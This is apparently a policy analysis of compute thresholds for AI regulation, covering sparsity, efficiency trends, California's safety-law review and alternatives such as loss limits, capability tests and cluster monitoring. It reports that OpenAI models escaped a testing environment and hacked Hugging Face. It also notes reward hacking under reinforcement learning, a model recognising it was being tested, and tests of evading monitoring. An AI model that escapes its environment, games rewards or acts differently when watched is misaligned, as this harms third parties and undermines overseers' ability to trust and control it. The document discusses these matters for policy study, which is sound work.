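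The disclosure four days later suggests that the hundredfold figure is too high for most of Anthropic's models. A model trained with just under 1e26 FLOP used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Under Nesov's revised assumptions, the Opus 4 models used about 7.5e25 FLOP, or 7.5 times the threshold. Sacks could still be right about the largest runs, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, a model from February 2025, is already 46 times the threshold.

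Using total instead of active parameters can also produce figures near 1e27. If a model with 5 trillion total parameters, the industry estimate for Fable 5, were trained on 30 trillion tokens, putting the total into 6ND would give 9e26 FLOP. With a sparsity factor of 8, the correct figure would be 1.1e26. There is no evidence that Sacks's number came from this mistake.

Sacks's point that richer companies can absorb compliance costs more easily is correct however much compute Claude took to train. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation of an H100, a run of 1e25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 1e26 about $140 million. If complying with a safety law cost $1 million a year, that would equal 7% of the cost of the smaller run and 0.7% of the cost of the larger one.

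How many small firms a compute threshold would burden depends on how the law defines a large developer. Under a revenue test like California's $500 million, a startup could train a model with well over 1e25 FLOP and stay exempt from the strictest duties. The EU has no such test for its 1e25 threshold. But a revenue test can miss a very capable model if the company that trained it has little revenue.

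### California's review

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. California's existing law, SB 53, didn't cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

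California published a review of its AI safety laws in November. McCandlish claims that the review found incidents outside the 1e26 threshold. The state's own announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), mentions dozens of recent incidents but doesn't connect them to a compute threshold. A law can also miss an incident because it defines reportable events too narrowly. That was probably part of the problem here, since the review recommends expanding incident reporting.

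The review also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Standards for every company would make the choice between 1e25 and 1e26 less important, but would make Sacks's worry about small firms more pressing.

### How much sparsity explains

Frontier models trained with less than 1e26 FLOP used far less compute than forecasters expected. In Epoch AI's median scenario from 2025, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6 times a year. Growth at that rate from the estimate for Grok 3 gives 2.1e27 FLOP by February 2026, more than 20 times the 1e26 FLOP that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. Some of this gap may be because Anthropic's runs were smaller than the largest ones elsewhere.

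Sparsity can explain only part of the rest. In measurements, models with a sparsity factor of 8 need roughly 2–4 times less training compute than dense models, and those with a factor of 30 need roughly 4–8 times less. If the leak is right, GPT-4 already had a factor of about 6.5, so most of that saving isn't new. Moving from a factor of 8 to 30 roughly halves the compute needed. If Nesov is right that Anthropic's models have factors of around 5 to 8, greater sparsity since GPT-4 explains almost none of the shortfall.

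The share also depends on how fast training methods have improved overall, and estimates of that differ enormously. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated gains of about sixfold a year. Because gains multiply, the shares in this table are calculated from logarithms:

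| Overall improvement | Gain over three years | Share if added sparsity saved 2× | Share if it saved 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 4.8× | 44% | More than the whole gain |
| Sixfold a year | 216× | 13% | 33% |

For a sixfold saving, developers would have to have moved from dense models to sparse models with a factor of about 30 within the three years. The GPT-4 leak contradicts this for OpenAI, so the twofold column is more realistic. On the faster estimate, at least four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from something else.

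Training after pretraining is one possible explanation. 凤凰网 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly identical losses, but scored 127 and 142.5. A sparser base model can't account for these gains, because the base models were no better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the gains still required some.

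Pretraining also became more efficient. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 had about the same effect as tripling the compute, on top of earlier gains.

No published study separates the effect of sparsity from those of better data, better optimisation and reinforcement learning at the scale of frontier models. The scaling laws behind the sparsity multipliers come from runs thousands of times smaller. Anthropic hasn't published a sparsity factor for any Claude model, and it has restricted what an evaluator with inside access could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

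### The case for a cheap first filter

Critics of compute thresholds often treat them as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended them for a more modest job, deciding which models a regulator should look at first. Their case rests mainly on practical advantages:

- A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts.
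- Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the developer's methods.
- It tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers.
- A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rules usually ends up with a weaker model.

Tests of the model's abilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler accepted that some models above a compute threshold would be harmless and that some below it would be dangerous.

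The disclosure most weakens the last item in the list. Heim and Koessler limited that claim to "a given model architecture and training algorithm" and expected improvements in both to weaken the threshold gradually, but a sixfold gain each year would weaken it quickly. Their advice to count only pretraining is also out of date. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14%. Epoch AI points out that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning, which can take a lot of compute that rules often omit.

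Still, the problem is mostly that the threshold is too high. A threshold of 1e26 FLOP misses some frontier models, but one of 1e25 would probably have caught nearly all of those that Anthropic described. With a compute threshold, a regulator can still compare a developer's figure with its chip records, and a developer can know before training whether it is likely to be covered.

Some risky models would fall below either threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that California's law wouldn't cover DeepSeek's models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By the 6ND formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7e24 FLOP to train, just under 1e25, but the compute that the formula leaves out probably brings the total just over. K3 could be on either side of 1e25.

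### How many models each threshold would catch

A threshold that is too low creates the opposite problem, because regulators can't examine hundreds of models closely. These are the main forecasts, all from the first half of 2025:

| Threshold | Date | Models caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103–306 | Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
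| 1e26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30, with scenarios from 10 to 80 | Epoch AI |
| 1e26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235, with scenarios from 61 to 528 | Epoch AI |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | 2030 alone | 11, with scenarios from 3 to 56 | Epoch AI |

The first three rows are running totals, and the last is a count for one year. A law that treats every later version as a separate model would cover more models than Epoch AI predicts. Epoch AI counts only notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

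Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the forecast for 2027 may be too high. Epoch AI based its compute projection on how much developers would invest in their largest training clusters. If developers used those clusters for experiments and many moderate runs instead of one very large run, investment could grow as forecast while few models crossed 1e26. Outsiders can't check how many models have crossed it so far, because most leading developers don't publish their training compute.

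The forecasts and the disclosure together show that a fixed threshold can catch more models every year and still miss some of the most capable. The Reason Foundation article praises California's law for being narrow but similarly argues that its threshold will miss efficient new models while continuing to flag older, inefficient ones.

### Alternatives to a fixed line

A legislature could lower the threshold at the rate at which training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grew sixfold per year, a threshold of 1e26 FLOP would have to fall to 1e25 in about 15 months. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, the same drop would take nearly four and a half years. Because the two rates differ so much, a schedule written into law could soon be far off, so an annual review seems safer.

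Heim and Koessler also give reasons to *raise* thresholds. Experience might show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, and cheaper computing brings more small developers above it. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise as that run grew, which would keep the number of models it covers manageable. But if another developer had just done a run of 2e27 FLOP, the threshold would have been 2e26 FLOP and would have missed the sort of model Anthropic described.

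Capability tests are a more direct measure of what regulators care about than compute is. Their main drawback is that they need a trained model, whereas a regulator can get a warning from a compute estimate months earlier. Testers can also miss abilities. Regulators can avoid some of these problems by using compute to decide which models to test, and test results to decide what the developer must do.

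**Developer spending.** A company that trains many models below 1e26 may still spend billions on research. Final training runs are a minority of R&D compute spending at the companies Epoch AI studied. A threshold based on total research spending would catch a developer like Anthropic no matter how efficient its final runs became. It would also cover the developer's weak models, and could miss a cheap model distilled from someone else's. Private companies' spending is also harder to verify than the use of a cluster.

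Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects compute but also improvements in methods and data, and missing those improvements is the main weakness of a FLOP count. Kaplan considers loss a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

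OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the capabilities index. Its o3 model had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game pretraining loss. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could make it look worse, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, and recover the ability through later training. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. In Anthropic's audits, its larger recent models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this pattern preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it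 was being tested.

A shared limit on loss would also require developers to measure it on the same text. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its published values can't be compared with Anthropic's.

Kaplan's preferred system keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check unreleased models. This system covers more of the risk than a compute threshold, but it needs far more access and cooperation, so it would be hard to apply to every developer that trains a large model.

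### Agreements that monitor computing clusters

Some proposals for an international slowdown rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the reasoning that nobody could use them without a monitored cluster. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such proposals, because unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train a dangerous model, or may soon be.

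At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100 chips for three months or 8,000 for a year. A run of 1e25 FLOP takes a tenth as many chips. Clusters of that size are much easier to hide than the largest data centres, and they could be in many places. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

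Nesov replied that the damage depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP and the new methods of 2026 cut that to a third, a model of equal ability would still need 1e26 FLOP, and one as strong as Fable 5.2 would need more. An agreement could still work if clusters capable of a training run that size were monitored. However, the 3e26 figure is an assumption, and further improvements would keep lowering the requirement.

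Another user, 2001zhaozhao, thought covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long. Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, though they would then have many more sites to cover. Keeping new training methods secret would also slow covert projects, but Plan A calls for publishing them.
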